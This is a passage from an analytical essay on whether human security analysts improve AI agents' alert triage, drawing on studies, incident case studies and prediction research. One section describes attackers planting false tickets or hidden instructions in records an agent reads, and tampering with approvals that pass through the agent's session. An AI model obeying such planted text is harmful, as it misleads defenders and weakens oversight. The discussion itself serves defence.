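The 0.97 is less impressive because all 30 findings were out of date, so an agent that reported a conflict every time would have scored 1.00. The agent had usually retrieved the contradicting evidence, which makes blind guessing unlikely, but the test doesn't measure how often it would report a conflict that doesn't exist. The architecture tasks have the opposite problem, because the live system matched the document in all 16. The policy tasks are the most informative, since only half of the systems complied, but a correct verdict that cited the wrong document could still earn half credit.

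In all three groups in this test, the agent found the right part of a document more often than it wrote the right query to the live system. People who defend human review usually assume the opposite, that the agent can already query the live data well and lacks only the context.

Yavin and colleagues work for a vendor. AI models did much of the grading without any calibration against experts, although a person reviewed every task and its expected answer. The documents included no tickets or conversations, which are where a change made the same night is most likely to be mentioned. The tasks were about configuration and compliance, and none required the agent to decide whether suspicious activity was an attack. The researchers also never ran the agent without the context, so although their results show that an agent can use a company's documents, they don't show how much the documents improve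 its decisions.

### What only people know

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes 14 months of fieldwork in a university's security centre, where the researchers built an agent to investigate alerts. They studied 108 tickets on which analysts chose to use it. The agent marked 40 of the alerts as uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of those as harmless. Fifteen of the 26 were the same alert about a tunnel, a connection that can make a private machine reachable from the internet. Students at the university run their own devices, and setting up tunnels is normal for them. The researchers write that this fact "lives in the analyst's head".

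An analyst could write this context down for the agent in one sentence. The agent was designed to let analysts edit its standing instructions, and 55 of the 108 tickets ran under instructions that an analyst had written. A search of closed tickets might also have shown the agent how often this alert had been harmless before. But neither an analyst nor an agent can use general knowledge about students to identify the one tunnel that belongs to an attacker. The 15 closures show that analysts were less cautious than the agent, but not that they were right, because nobody independently checked the closures.

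Analysts also filled gaps by hand on 12 tickets, where the agent's tools had returned nothing about the device, the user or the content of the traffic. Better tools or fuller records could presumably close many of these gaps.

Some local knowledge is hard to put into words but shows in analysts' decisions. In *REFINE*, Chen, Long and Wang (2026) used an AI model to turn a large company's past decisions into written triage rules. For each of four kinds of alert, the model drew up rules from 100 past alerts and the analysts' decisions on them, then revised the rules until an agent following them escalated every alert the analysts had escalated. The researchers then compared agents with and without the rules on 150 later alerts of each kind.

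| Kind of alert | Decisions that matched analysts', without rules | With rules | Analysts' escalations that the agent also escalated, without rules | With rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing emails | 49% | 63% | 98% | 100% |
| Suspicious programs on a machine | 72% | 78% | 77% | 81% |
| Access to stored login credentials | 55% | 54% | 83% | 100% |
| Contact with attackers' servers | 89% | 98% | 100% | 100% |

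The rules helped on most measures. This comparison is more direct than the one Yavin and colleagues made, though the rules mix business context with general lessons about triage. The agent was also scored against the analysts' decisions, so if analysts habitually dismissed a certain kind of attack, the agent would learn to dismiss it too and score well for doing so.

The rules soon became less accurate. On the credential alerts, the agent's decisions matched the analysts' in 91% of the cases it learned from but only 54% of the later alerts. Chen and colleagues traced the drop to new software. In the later period, 87.7% of the harmless alerts came from programs absent from the earlier sample, such as new security tools and employee applications. The agent correctly ignored 87.5% of the familiar programs but only 47.4% of the unfamiliar ones. A list of approved installations might have prevented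 many of these errors. Chen and colleagues propose relearning the rules from the latest decisions, but a company that stopped having analysts triage alerts would have no new decisions for the agent to learn from.

An agent could also ask a person for the context it lacks. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) tests this on coding and database tasks from which the designers removed necessary information. With complete information, agents solved 75–89% of the tasks in at least one of three attempts. When they had a tool for asking a person but had to decide when to use it, they solved only 4–24%. Training improved this judgment in one mid-sized model, so the weakness may not last.

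The people who can answer are also busy. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models one person who answers questions from many agents and is only sometimes available. Each agent can keep searching the records while it waits, and withdraws its question if it finds the answer. In a security centre, the person who can answer may well be the administrator who made the change, and the agent could write to that person without going through an analyst.

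### What the organisation keeps secret

Information about an unannounced merger is written down, but the company restricts it to a short list of people. This kind of context can matter, since two of the three mergers in the FBI's notice were still secret when the ransomware attacks happened. The people on the list could let an agent read the deal files, but they have good reasons not to. The agent writes reports that many employees can read, and a leak could break securities law or ruin the deal.

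A company could instead give the agent only the part of the secret it needs. Someone on the list could register that two named accounts may copy files to a named server between eight and eleven in the evening, without giving the reason. The agent could then match the activity to the permission, as it would to a maintenance ticket. An unexplained permission is still a hint that something is going on, and an intruder would benefit from registering one.

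Rules about who may read what are also poorly suited to agents. *Context Kubernetes* (2026), a design for supplying company knowledge to agents, notes that the usual access rules cover human identities but not software that acts on a person's behalf. If an agent working for a whole security team can read everything that any member can read, it may reveal restricted facts to the others. If it can read only what every member can read, it will miss some of the context. The paper also found that on all four large vendors' agent platforms it examined, a person's approval passes through the same session or conversation as the agent's work. Anyone who gained control of that conversation might be able to tamper with the approval.

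Confidentiality can also limit the choice of AI model. Chen and colleagues ruled out models that run only on an outside provider's computers because the company's alert data could not leave its premises. Banstola and colleagues ran their agent on the university's own hardware to keep names and internal addresses in-house.

Secret context gives most analysts no advantage over the agent, because they aren't told it either. A head of security might be told, but one person cannot review every alert.

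### Stale, conflicting and planted records

Records can mislead an agent when they are out of date. A ticket may describe a migration that someone has since postponed, or an asset list may name an owner who left last year. Storing a date with each claim, as Yavin and colleagues do, lets the agent see how old the claim is, but not whether it is still true. The agent can check a claim about how a system is configured against the live system, but it can't check a claim about why someone made a change that way.

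Conflicting sources pose a different problem. Suppose the change calendar lists a migration for tonight, but someone has posted in the team's channel that it is cancelled. The agent can notice the conflict, but it still has to decide which source to believe. Yavin and colleagues left that choice out of their scoring because they think each organisation should make it. One sensible policy is to treat the copy as unexplained until someone confirms it, so a person would still be needed in a small share of cases.

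An attacker who has already broken in may also be able to plant a false explanation where the agent will read it, such as in a ticket or shared document. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their agents can be sensitive to hidden instructions in what they read and to incomplete context. Every planted record also makes genuine ones less useful, just as migration records lost much of their value in the bulk-copy example when attackers timed their work to coincide with migrations.

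Knowing who wrote a record and when also helps here. A ticket deserves little weight if its author is the account under suspicion, or if it appeared only after the copying began. A planted ticket can fool an analyst too, unless the analyst calls the person named on it. As a further safeguard, *An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) proposes a design in which new alerts and analysts' corrections can update the agent's context, but a person must review any change to its long-term memory that would affect later reasoning. This review is useful work for people, and much less work than reviewing every alert.

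### How much of the human advantage will last

Where analysts are ahead only because the agent isn't connected to the tickets, the asset list or the policies, their advantage is temporary. Companies already know how to build those connections, although agents still make mistakes with the records they can access.

Connecting an agent to other systems doesn't help with changes that nobody recorded, but analysts may not know about those changes either. When a new security tool flooded one network with test messages, the networking team was as puzzled as the analyst. The person who knows about an unrecorded change is usually the one who made it. An analyst may be more likely than an agent to guess who that is and get a quick answer, particularly in a small company where everyone knows everyone. This advantage comes from knowing people, and it shrinks if staff get used to answering an agent's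 messages.

People keep a more durable advantage where the organisation has not yet made a decision. An agent can read that someone accepted a risk last year, but it has nothing to read if nobody has decided whether the company would tolerate an hour's outage tonight. Someone with the authority must then decide, and that is often the manager responsible for the system, not the analyst on duty.

Some evidence also suggests that analysts reach correct verdicts without knowing the facts behind them. Moosmann and colleagues asked 12 full-time analysts to judge six cases from their own security centre and explain each verdict. The verdict was correct in 83% of the answers, but only 39% of the explanations gave the actual cause, so at least 44% of the answers combined a correct verdict with a wrong or imprecise reason. Some analysts complained of missing information although they had all the necessary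 tools. Neither expertise nor confidence was associated with better explanations.

Twelve people at one centre are too few to establish a general rate, and the explanations covered technical causes as well as business ones. Still, the result suggests that some of what looks like knowledge of the organisation is recognition of familiar alerts. An agent can learn part of that skill from past decisions, as the agent with learned rules did, but it may fail in the same way when the software changes. Analysts who can't state their reasons will also struggle to write them down for an agent, so their advantage may last longer.

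## Whether analysts can judge without live telemetry

The third premise is that the analyst has the relevant context in time. The analyst on duty must know about the launch or the merger, and must also know enough technical facts to tell whether it explains the alert. If a migration is planned for Saturday night, for example, the analyst also needs to know which account is copying which files. An analyst who doesn't look at the logs has to rely on the agent for that information.

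### Who knows about a launch or a merger

Most employees may know that their company is launching a product, but the marketing and product teams have the details that matter for an alert (the hour, the advertised page, the expected number of visitors). Only a few executives, lawyers and bankers know about a merger before it is announced. The administrator or supplier doing maintenance knows about it. These people don't usually work in the security centre, so an analyst has this context only if one of them passes it on.

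An outsourced analyst watches many companies and has less contact with these people. Outsiders can still pick up local knowledge, as Eye Security's analyst did by recognising a tool that a customer's IT provider used. But recognising a tool that keeps appearing in alerts is easier than knowing what one customer has planned for the evening.

At night, the analyst may have nobody to ask. Suppose context from colleagues would change 40 decisions a month, alerts arrive evenly around the clock, and colleagues answer questions only during office hours. Office hours are 40 of the week's 168 hours, so the analyst could get an answer in time for about 10 of the 40 decisions. Maintenance is a partial exception, because an administrator working at midnight may answer the phone. For attacks, the share of decisions answered in time is probably below a quarter, since CISA and Semperis both describe attackers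 who prefer weekends and holidays.

A company can keep every shift informed with a calendar of launches and planned work, and a handover note for anything unusual. But an AI agent can read those too, so the analyst's advantage is mainly in knowing what people tell each other but don't write down, and outsourced and night-shift analysts hear the least of that.

### A television programme and a government website

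In May 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was taking public comments on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike. On 7 May its comment website failed for a time, and the agency announced that attackers had flooded it. The FCC's Office of Inspector General investigated and rejected that claim in *Alleged Multiple Distributed Denial-Of-Service (DDoS) Attacks* (2018). The surge in traffic had begun minutes after the comedian John Oliver finished a television segment on net neutrality, according to Nextgov's *FCC IG Says the Alleged Net Neutrality DDoS Attack Never Happened* (2018). Oliver had encouraged viewers to comment, and further spikes matched the timing of the programme's social media posts.

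Federal Times (2018), which quotes the investigators at length, reports that someone from the programme had emailed the FCC's press office about the segment before it aired. The press office therefore had the explanation, but the agency decided not to reply and nobody told the IT department.

That failure to pass on a message only partly explains what happened, because the chief information officer, David Bray, knew about the programme by the next day. When other officials raised it as a possible cause, Bray replied that he was "99.9% confident" that outsiders were deliberately tying up the server, and argued that the programme had prompted internet trolls to target the site. He cited the many visits that had produced no comment and the supposed bots coming from cloud providers. However, visits could also have produced no comment because the site was too overloaded to accept any, even without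 an attacker.

The investigators expected Bray's claim to rest on an analysis of the logs, but nobody had done one. They found a little suspicious traffic and could not entirely rule out individual attacks, but they considered the amount far too small to have slowed the site. Bray therefore had the context but lacked the technical facts he needed to know how to use it.

Gizmodo's *Here’s the Internal Report Proving the FCC Made Up a Cyberattack* quotes the investigators' view that the IT department might have prevented or reduced the disruption if someone had warned it. A warning would have been most useful before the disruption, when staff could still have prepared the site for more visitors. The case calls for caution for two reasons. A friend of Bray's told Gizmodo that the investigators had never contacted Bray, so his side is missing. Senator Ron Wyden also called the attack story "convenient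 cover" for ignoring the public. If he was right about the motive, better information might not have changed what the agency announced.

### The Australian census

On 9 August 2016, millions of Australian households were due to fill in a census form for the Australian Bureau of Statistics (ABS), many of them on a website that IBM ran, so everyone involved knew when the traffic would come. IBM had based its defence on business context. Only people in Australia had to respond, so network providers would block all overseas traffic if an attack came. Parliament of Australia's *The conduct of the 2016 census* points out that this plan had a technical gap, because the site's own password resets relied on traffic from overseas.

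At 7.28 pm a real but small attack, the fourth that day, got past the block and overwhelmed the site. A monitoring screen then appeared to show a burst of data leaving the system. The screen plotted every reading as if it covered 60 seconds, but during the attack the readings covered varying periods, some several minutes long. Five minutes of ordinary traffic plotted as one minute's would appear as five times the real rate. Some IBM employees thought someone might be stealing census data, and the ABS decided to close the site.

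A detail of how the screen handled time explained the burst. That detail was presumably in the software or known to whoever had set it up, but neither the IBM staff on duty nor the ABS could explain what they saw. The head of the ABS did have reason to doubt a breach, because the census data was encrypted from end to end and only the ABS held the keys. He later said he was "confident all along that there was no breach". He kept the site closed anyway because he could not yet account for the alert and wanted to be able to assure the public that the data was safe. The parliamentary committee considered the closure correct. The decision is reasonable under the earlier rule for containment, since a theft of census data would have done so much harm that even a small chance of one could justify an expensive closure.

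The ABS also asked for help from the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber security and signals intelligence agency. iTnews' *ABS told to end 'cosy' IBM lock-in after Census fail* reports that a government review concluded the directorate's staff "would be of minimal use" in tracing the burst, because they did not know the details of the system. An outsourced analyst new to a customer may have much the same problem.

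It is hard to say how much downtime the false alarm caused. According to ANZSOG's (2022) case study of the census, IBM had the site working again at 10.26 pm, and staff confirmed at around 2.30 am that the alarm was false. The site then stayed closed for another 36 hours while the ABS checked the routers and strengthened its protection against further attacks. That suggests the false alarm added about four hours at most. But a minister said the next morning, in a statement published by the Australian Treasury (2016), that the form would have stayed online if the attack, the router failure and the false alarm had not happened together.

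Live telemetry caused this mistake. An agent relying on the same screen would have seen the same burst. The uneven intervals might have been noticed by an agent that could read the routers' own records, or by an engineer who knew to check them.

### Cloudflare's outage

Cloudflare carries and protects the traffic of many websites. On 18 November 2025 much of its network began returning errors, and its staff at first suspected a very large attack. Its chief executive, Matthew Prince, explains what actually happened in a report published that day, *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*.

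At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the permissions on a database. Every five minutes, a query to that database produced a file that Cloudflare's software uses to recognise bots. After the change, the query returned duplicate rows, and the file doubled in size and exceeded a fixed limit, which crashed the software that read it. Visitors to customers' sites began seeing errors at 11:28.

Several things made this look like an attack. The network kept recovering and failing again, which Prince writes was very unusual for an internal error. This happened because engineers were updating the database gradually, so the query sometimes produced a good file and sometimes a bad one. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's systems, coincidentally went down at the same time. Staff also knew about recent large attacks from Aisuru, a network of hijacked machines, and wondered in their chat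 room whether this was another.

The people who changed the permissions knew what they had done but had no reason to connect it with a bot filter. Whoever wrote the query had assumed, months or years earlier, that the database would list each column once, and nobody had checked that assumption against the new permissions. No one person seems to have known the whole explanation. Prince does not say which responders knew about the change or when they first considered it.

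By 13:37 the team was confident that the file was the cause, and by 14:30 it had restored most traffic. An agent or a person with access to the record of changes could have pointed out at once that someone had altered a database 23 minutes before the first errors. But the timing would only have made that change one possible cause among however many other changes Cloudflare had made that morning. Someone still had to trace it through the query and the file to the crash, which takes technical knowledge and access to the live systems.

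In this case, knowing about current events made the wrong explanation more convincing. The Aisuru attacks were real and recent, just as the television programme really had drawn attention to the FCC. Such context raises the probability of an attack before anyone looks at the evidence, but it does harm when people then read ambiguous evidence as confirmation.

All three incidents became public because the first explanation was wrong and someone investigated. When an analyst remembers the launch and closes the alert, there is rarely an official report. The three incidents therefore show that such failures are possible but can't be used to estimate how often they happen. None of them involved an AI agent making the decision.

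### When the agent's summary is all the analyst sees

Analysts who work with an AI agent often get the technical facts as a short summary written by the agent. This saves a lot of reading, but it means their check of the agent's verdict is no longer independent. If the agent misreads a log and closes a real attack as harmless, its summary will usually contain the same misreading and so seem to support the verdict.

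Suppose an agent wrongly closes 100 attacks. A reviewer who reads the logs separately catches 80 of them and misses 20. An equally skilled reviewer reads only the agent's summary. In 75 of the cases, the summary repeats the agent's error and contains nothing to contradict it, so this reviewer misses all 75. The reviewer catches 20 of the other 25, and so misses 80 attacks in total.

Analysts can use business context to catch some of those 75. If the summary attributes a large copy to the finance department's migration, an analyst who knows that finance postponed the migration has an independent reason to doubt the summary. But knowing the company's plans won't help an analyst detect the error if the agent wrongly reports that a machine blocked some malware before it ran.

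*Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response* (Kramer, Rosique and colleagues, 2025) measured how often such summaries go wrong. The study involved 18 security analysts at Google and 50 real incidents from 2022 and 2023. For each incident, a language model wrote a summary from everything in the ticket except the final summary, including the notes that analysts had made during the investigation. Fifteen of the analysts read the tickets and compared the model's summary with the one a colleague had written at the time, without being told which was which. They preferred the human summary in 61% of 211 comparisons.

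| Type of incident | Preferred the human summary | Model's summary omitted important details | Model's summary contained inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud intrusion | 67% | 23% | 51% |
| Coin mining | 49% | 26% | 42% |
| Exposed credentials | 60% | 38% | 43% |
| Malware | 79% | 62% | 40% |
| Phishing | 49% | 24% | 34% |
| All | 61% | 35% | 42% |

Some of the errors would matter a lot to someone deciding whether to contain an attack. One summary implied that malware had never run, when its first stage had. Another made a machine seem more critical than it was. In a third, the model wrote that the ticket had been closed because no action was needed, but the closing note gave a lack of data as the reason. A reader of that summary would wrongly think there was evidence that the system was safe.

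The percentages count the flaws analysts mentioned when they explained their choice. Nobody asked them at this stage to list every error, so the true rates could be higher. In 41% of comparisons, analysts praised the model's summary for being more complete, often because it contained details the human author had left out. But they found factual errors in the human summaries in only 4% of comparisons.

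The researchers may also have caused some of the omissions by telling the model to write two or three sentences for a junior colleague and to leave out technical words and dates. That format may suit a final report to managers or lawyers, but it doesn't suit an analyst who has to match an alert to a maintenance ticket. If the summary mentions a copy at the weekend but leaves out the account and the hour, the analyst can only check whether a migration was planned for that weekend. A match that broad is as weak as one with a loosely written ticket, so the analyst could wrongly close the alert even if the ticket is precise and correct.

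The model was Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the analysts took part between July and December 2024. Google had released newer generations by the time the paper appeared in August 2025, and today's models probably make fewer of these errors, but they still make some. In 2026, Tsegai and colleagues found that most of the agent designs they tested still treated an empty search as a sign of innocence, which is close to the mistake about the closed ticket. Kramer and colleagues' model also had an easier job than an agent that investigates alone, because analysts had already investigated and written down their findings.

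In a second experiment, analysts turned 75 of the model's drafts into finished summaries, correcting at least one factual error in 59% of them. Two analysts who had not taken part before then compared each result with the original human summary. They preferred the joint version in 77% of 150 comparisons, preferred the original in 11%, and rated the rest about equal. Some of this advantage may reflect working conditions, since the analysts who wrote the originals were handling real incidents and may have had less time. The comparison also leaves out the model working alone, so it does not directly show that analysts and the model do better together than either does alone, though the model's own summaries had done worse than the human ones in the first experiment.

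This result is weak evidence that analysts can judge without telemetry, because the analysts who corrected the drafts had the whole ticket. It suggests that people can correct an agent's account of an incident when they can see the evidence. One of the analysts found it "mentally taxing" to work out whether the model had made any errors, and expected it to be easier for someone who already knew the case. An analyst who first learns of an incident from the agent's summary has neither the evidence nor prior knowledge of the case.

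An analyst could check the two or three facts on which the decision depends without reading billions of events if a summary gave the account, machine, action and time, and linked each statement to the log entry behind it. Links don't help with entries the agent never retrieved, so the analyst also needs to be able to run their own searches.

### Arriving late and out of practice

Even with full access, an analyst may be badly placed to use it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper on industrial plants and other automated systems. She argued that designers automate a process because they consider people unreliable, but leave people the tasks that the designers can't work out how to automate. The operator has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. People are poor at watching a system in which almost nothing goes wrong,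 and the operator has to take over in exactly the conditions the designers did not foresee.

Taking over requires skills that fade without use and a sense of what the process is doing at that moment, which an operator builds up by running it. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants arrived a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get this sense. An operator called in by an alarm doesn't have that time. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

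InfoQ's *AI Is Transforming Incident Response* describes a 2026 discussion in which people from Uptime Labs, Chime and Rootly applied similar reasoning to AI. They mostly discussed failures of software in use, but much of what they said also applies to attacks. As AI takes the routine incidents, people get less practice on easy cases and are left with the unusual and ambiguous ones. They join after the AI has done much of the first investigation, so they have missed how the incident developed. They may also remain responsible for decisions they no longer have the expertise to make confidently.

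Analysts can quickly lose practice when an agent handles most alerts. As a rough example, suppose ten analysts investigate 200 alerts a day, or 20 each. If an agent takes over 99% of them, two a day remain, so each analyst gets one a week, and it will be one the agent could not resolve. A new analyst would need almost four years to work through as many alerts as a predecessor saw in ten days, and would never see the ordinary ones.

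These arguments rest on reasoning and experience from other fields, and they include no measurement of how fast analysts' skills fade. A security centre also differs from a chemical plant. Its logs record what happened, so an analyst who joins late can go back to the beginning if the attack is slow enough. An accurate timeline from the agent could make catching up quicker than it was with a colleague's scattered notes. Routine alerts are also not always good practice, because an analyst who closes the same harmless alert every morning may mostly be learning to dismiss it.

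Analysts can also lose a less obvious form of practice when an agent writes up incidents for them. One of the Google analysts told Kramer and colleagues that writing the summary was a chance to check that the investigation had answered all its original questions and that everything made sense. It also helped the analyst remember the case months later. Someone who only approves the agent's summaries loses that chance to reflect, and some of the memory of past incidents on which local knowledge depends.

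AI may also give analysts more changes to keep track of. In the discussion InfoQ describes, the number of incidents depends on how many changes people make to their software and how likely each change is to cause a failure. If AI tools let a company release several times as many changes, the analyst on duty will know about a smaller share of them, even if each is as safe as before. At Cloudflare, a single database change was enough to mislead the people who ran the network.

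The participants recommend simulations and regular exercises. Exercises can help analysts stay able to search logs and recognise an intrusion, but they can't teach them about a merger nobody has mentioned. Kramer and colleagues suggest that analysts regularly review a sample of finished summaries to check that the quality hasn't dropped. If the analysts investigated those cases from the raw logs before reading the summaries, the same hours would keep them in practice and reveal errors that don't show in the summaries. Their investigations would also provide the new human decisions that agents with learned rules need when the company's software changes.

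## Whether people with extra knowledge improve machine decisions in other fields

The fourth premise is that the analyst uses context well, which includes knowing when to leave the agent's decision unchanged. Even an analyst who knows about tonight's migration and has seen the right log entries can make that decision worse. For more than seventy years, researchers have studied how well doctors, judges, sales planners and others use context when they can overrule a statistical prediction.

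### The broken-leg case

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). A formula based on a professor's age, academic field and personality gives a 90% chance that he will go to the cinema tonight. If his doctor then reports that he has just broken his leg, any sensible person would abandon the formula's prediction. A broken-leg case is one where a rare fact that the formula leaves out makes its prediction wrong.

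Meehl accepted that such cases exist but was less sure that clinicians could tell them from ordinary ones. His book gathered about 20 studies comparing clinicians' predictions with statistical ones, and the statistical method did at least as well in every study. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1989), in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment*, concluded that clinicians who are free to override a formula see too many exceptions, so their wrong changes outnumber their right ones. Most exceptions that people see in practice are much less definite than a broken leg, which is hard to mistake and almost certainly prevents a trip to the cinema.

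In an invented example, a formula is right in 900 of 1,000 cases. Ten of its 100 errors are true broken legs, and a reviewer corrects all ten. The reviewer also mistakes 40 ordinary cases for exceptions. The formula was right in about 36 of those, so overriding it creates 36 errors and corrects four. Counting the ten broken legs, the reviewer's overrides add 22 errors overall.

If both kinds of error are equally harmful, overriding a yes-or-no verdict helps only when the verdict is more likely to be wrong than right. A person therefore needs stronger evidence to override a more accurate machine. To overturn a verdict that is right 99% of the time, a new fact must be more than 99 times as common when the verdict is wrong as when it is right. The migration record in the bulk-copy example was 30 times as common in harmless copies as in attacks. If an agent's verdict of "attack" were right 99%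 of the time, finding that record would still leave a 77% chance of an attack.

The largest review of the older evidence is *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), which covers 136 studies. Mechanical methods were about 10% more accurate on average. They did substantially better in 33–47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and clinicians did substantially better in 6–16%. Meehl later put the clinicians' share at "not more than 5 percent", in a preface quoted in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*.

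Many of these studies compared a person working alone with a formula working alone, so they are only indirect evidence about a person who sees the formula's prediction and adds a fact to it. But the clinicians did relatively worse when the available information included an interview with the patient, which is discouraging because an interview is where a clinician would expect to learn what a formula leaves out.

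### When extra knowledge has to help

Let *X* be the information that the agent has, such as telemetry and any records it can read, and let *C* be the context that only the analyst has. Someone who has both can always ignore *C*, so the best possible decisions can't get worse:

lowest expected cost using *X* and *C* ≤ lowest expected cost using *X* alone

The two sides are equal if *C* never changes the best decision. This happens when *X* already implies *C*. For example, an analyst may point out that a machine is the company's vulnerability scanner when the agent has already found this in the asset list. It also happens when *C* changes the chance of an attack without moving it across the threshold for containment.

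Real people may fall short of the best possible decisions. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, divide the effect of giving a person an AI's advice into the value of the new information and a penalty for using it badly. The same accounting works in the other direction, for an analyst's context added to an agent's verdict:

gain over the agent alone = value of *C* given *X* − penalty for using *C* badly

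The value is the most that *C* could reduce losses. The penalty is how much more loss the analyst's decisions cause than the best decisions from the same information would have. The penalty is never below zero, and analysts add value only if it is smaller than the value of their context. The equation assumes that the agent makes the best use of *X*. If it doesn't, an analyst can also add value by correcting the agent's mistakes, which takes no knowledge of the business.

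The value of *C* on its own is a poor guide to its value in combination with other evidence. Amin and colleagues give the example of a very rare disease, where a doctor's observations and an AI's analysis may each be too weak alone to justify treatment. The equivalent in security is an alert with a 0.1% chance of being an attack. Suppose the telemetry contains a sign that is 20 times as common in attacks as in harmless activity. Suppose also that an analyst knows the account's owner resigned on Friday, and that this is independent evidence of the same strength. Each fact alone raises the chance to 2%, below the 4.8% threshold for an ordinary day, so neither the agent alone nor an analyst who knew only about the resignation would stop the activity. Together, the two facts raise the chance to 29%.

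The penalty can be large even when everything the person knows is true. Suppose software forecasts 100,000 visits to a company's website on each of ten days. The forecast is exactly right on nine days, but on the tenth the company launches a product and the site gets 200,000 visits, so the total error is 100,000. An analyst who knows the launch date raises that day's forecast to 180,000 and leaves the others alone, which cuts the total error to 20,000.

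Another analyst also knows that a launch is coming, but adds 20,000 visits to every forecast. The launch-day forecast is now 80,000 too low and the other nine are each 20,000 too high, for a total error of 260,000. Although the analyst was right about the launch, the adjustment made the forecasts worse overall, because every 1,000 visits added to each forecast cuts the launch-day error by 1,000 but adds 9,000 to the total error on the other days.

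The result depends partly on how much harm a large error does. If the harm grows with the square of the error, because a badly overloaded site collapses, adding 10,000 to every forecast reduces the harm by 10%, while raising only the launch-day forecast to 180,000 reduces it by 96%.

*Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* (Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong, 2026) reports an online experiment in which participants predicted demand for 20 products while seeing an algorithm's predictions. Participants tended to average their own prediction with the algorithm's, using about the same weights for every product, whether or not they had useful private information about it. They therefore followed the algorithm too closely when they knew something it left out, and not closely enough when they didn't. This raised prediction error by 20–61%.

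Balakrishnan and colleagues also tested two remedies. In a second experiment, they showed participants which kinds of information the algorithm used, and error fell by 25%, even when its inner workings stayed hidden. In a third, they steered participants away from averaging and towards using only their private information to decide how far to depart from the algorithm, which cut error by 34%.

Both remedies would be easy to try in a security centre. An agent can list the records it consulted, so that an analyst can see whether it checked the maintenance calendar. The centre can then ask the analyst for any fact missing from the list and how much that fact should change the verdict. Asking whether the alert looks like an attack instead encourages the analyst to form a second opinion and average it with the agent's.

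### A test for knowledge that the machine lacks

A person can have useful information that a machine lacks and still be less accurate. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with an outcome that is the sum of two parts, only one of which is recorded in the data. The algorithm measures the recorded part precisely. The expert sees both parts but registers only whether each is high or low. The expert can easily be less accurate overall, so comparing accuracy would not reveal that the expert's judgment contains information no algorithm could get from the recorded part alone.

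Their test instead checks whether the expert's decisions help predict the outcome among cases with the same algorithm inputs. They look for pairs of cases with identical inputs and randomly swap the expert's two decisions within each pair. If the expert had nothing to add, the swapped decisions should be about as accurate as the real ones. They repeat the shuffle 1,000 times and count how often the shuffled decisions are at least as accurate as the real ones.

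The researchers applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to the emergency departments of three American hospitals between 2014 and 2018 with bleeding in the gut. A standard score uses nine facts, such as blood pressure and pulse, to rate the risk. They treated a decision to admit a patient as a prediction that the patient would need urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, die within 30 days, or return to hospital within 30 days of going home.

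| Rule for admission | Share admitted | Correct decisions | Patients with a bad outcome who were admitted | Other patients sent home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' judgment | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Score above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The doctors' low accuracy is partly a choice, since sending home someone who then bleeds to death is much worse than an unnecessary night in hospital. Still, admitting everyone with a score above 2 would have caught nearly as many serious cases and sent far more of the other patients home.

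The doctors nevertheless knew something that the score left out. In 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs to the score, swapping the doctors' decisions would have made the result worse in 42 pairs and better in two. In the other 956, it would have made no difference, because the doctors had treated both patients alike or both had the same outcome. Chance would almost never produce a split of 42 to two. The doctors may have asked about blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely and which the score omits.

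That example also limits the finding, because a hospital could record the use of blood thinners and add it to the formula, just as a company can connect an agent to its change calendar. Admission may also create the outcome it predicts, because a patient in hospital is more likely to get urgent treatment. Specialists generally decided on that treatment, which reduces the problem, but Alur and colleagues acknowledge that their test doesn't allow for decisions that affect the outcome. They describe passing the test as a necessary condition for complementarity. Someone still has to find a way to add the doctors' information without making the score less accurate.

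*Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) adapted the test to people who intervene as well as predict. The researchers studied a trial at Georgia State University that gave 520 students intensive advising, supported by computer-generated warnings, and 517 students ordinary advising. The intensive programme increased the graduation rate by 7% after six years. Advisers recorded 5,269 meetings and chose from a list of 20 interventions, such as correcting a student's timetable or suggesting career counselling. For five of the 20, the advisers' choices were related to students' later grades or persistence even after the researchers accounted for the data an algorithm could have used. From this, they estimate that two out of three interventions plausibly drew on knowledge unavailable to an algorithm. The advisers' notes often mention such information, including money troubles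 and personal circumstances.

The estimate is generous because advice that helps every student equally would also produce a relation between advice and grades, even if advisers gave it at random. Schechtman and colleagues acknowledge that the test can't prove expertise and that no analysis of observational data could. The trial had no group that followed the software without an adviser, so it can't show what advisers added to the software. Georgia State was also the only one of eleven institutions in the wider trial with a significant positive effect.

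A security centre could run the same test on pairs of alerts that look identical to its agent but that analysts treated differently. It would need a great many pairs, because if one alert in 10,000 comes from an attack, almost every pair consists of two harmless alerts, and swapping the decisions on those does not change the number of errors. Containment also changes what an attacker does next, which causes the same problem as a hospital admission.

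### Sales forecasts, stock and bail

Company sales forecasts are the closest parallel to an alert during a product launch. Software predicts next month's sales from past sales, and planners then adjust the prediction for promotions and other events that the software leaves out. *Effective Forecasting and Judgmental Adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) analysed more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four companies. In three of the four, the planners' adjustments improved accuracy on average.

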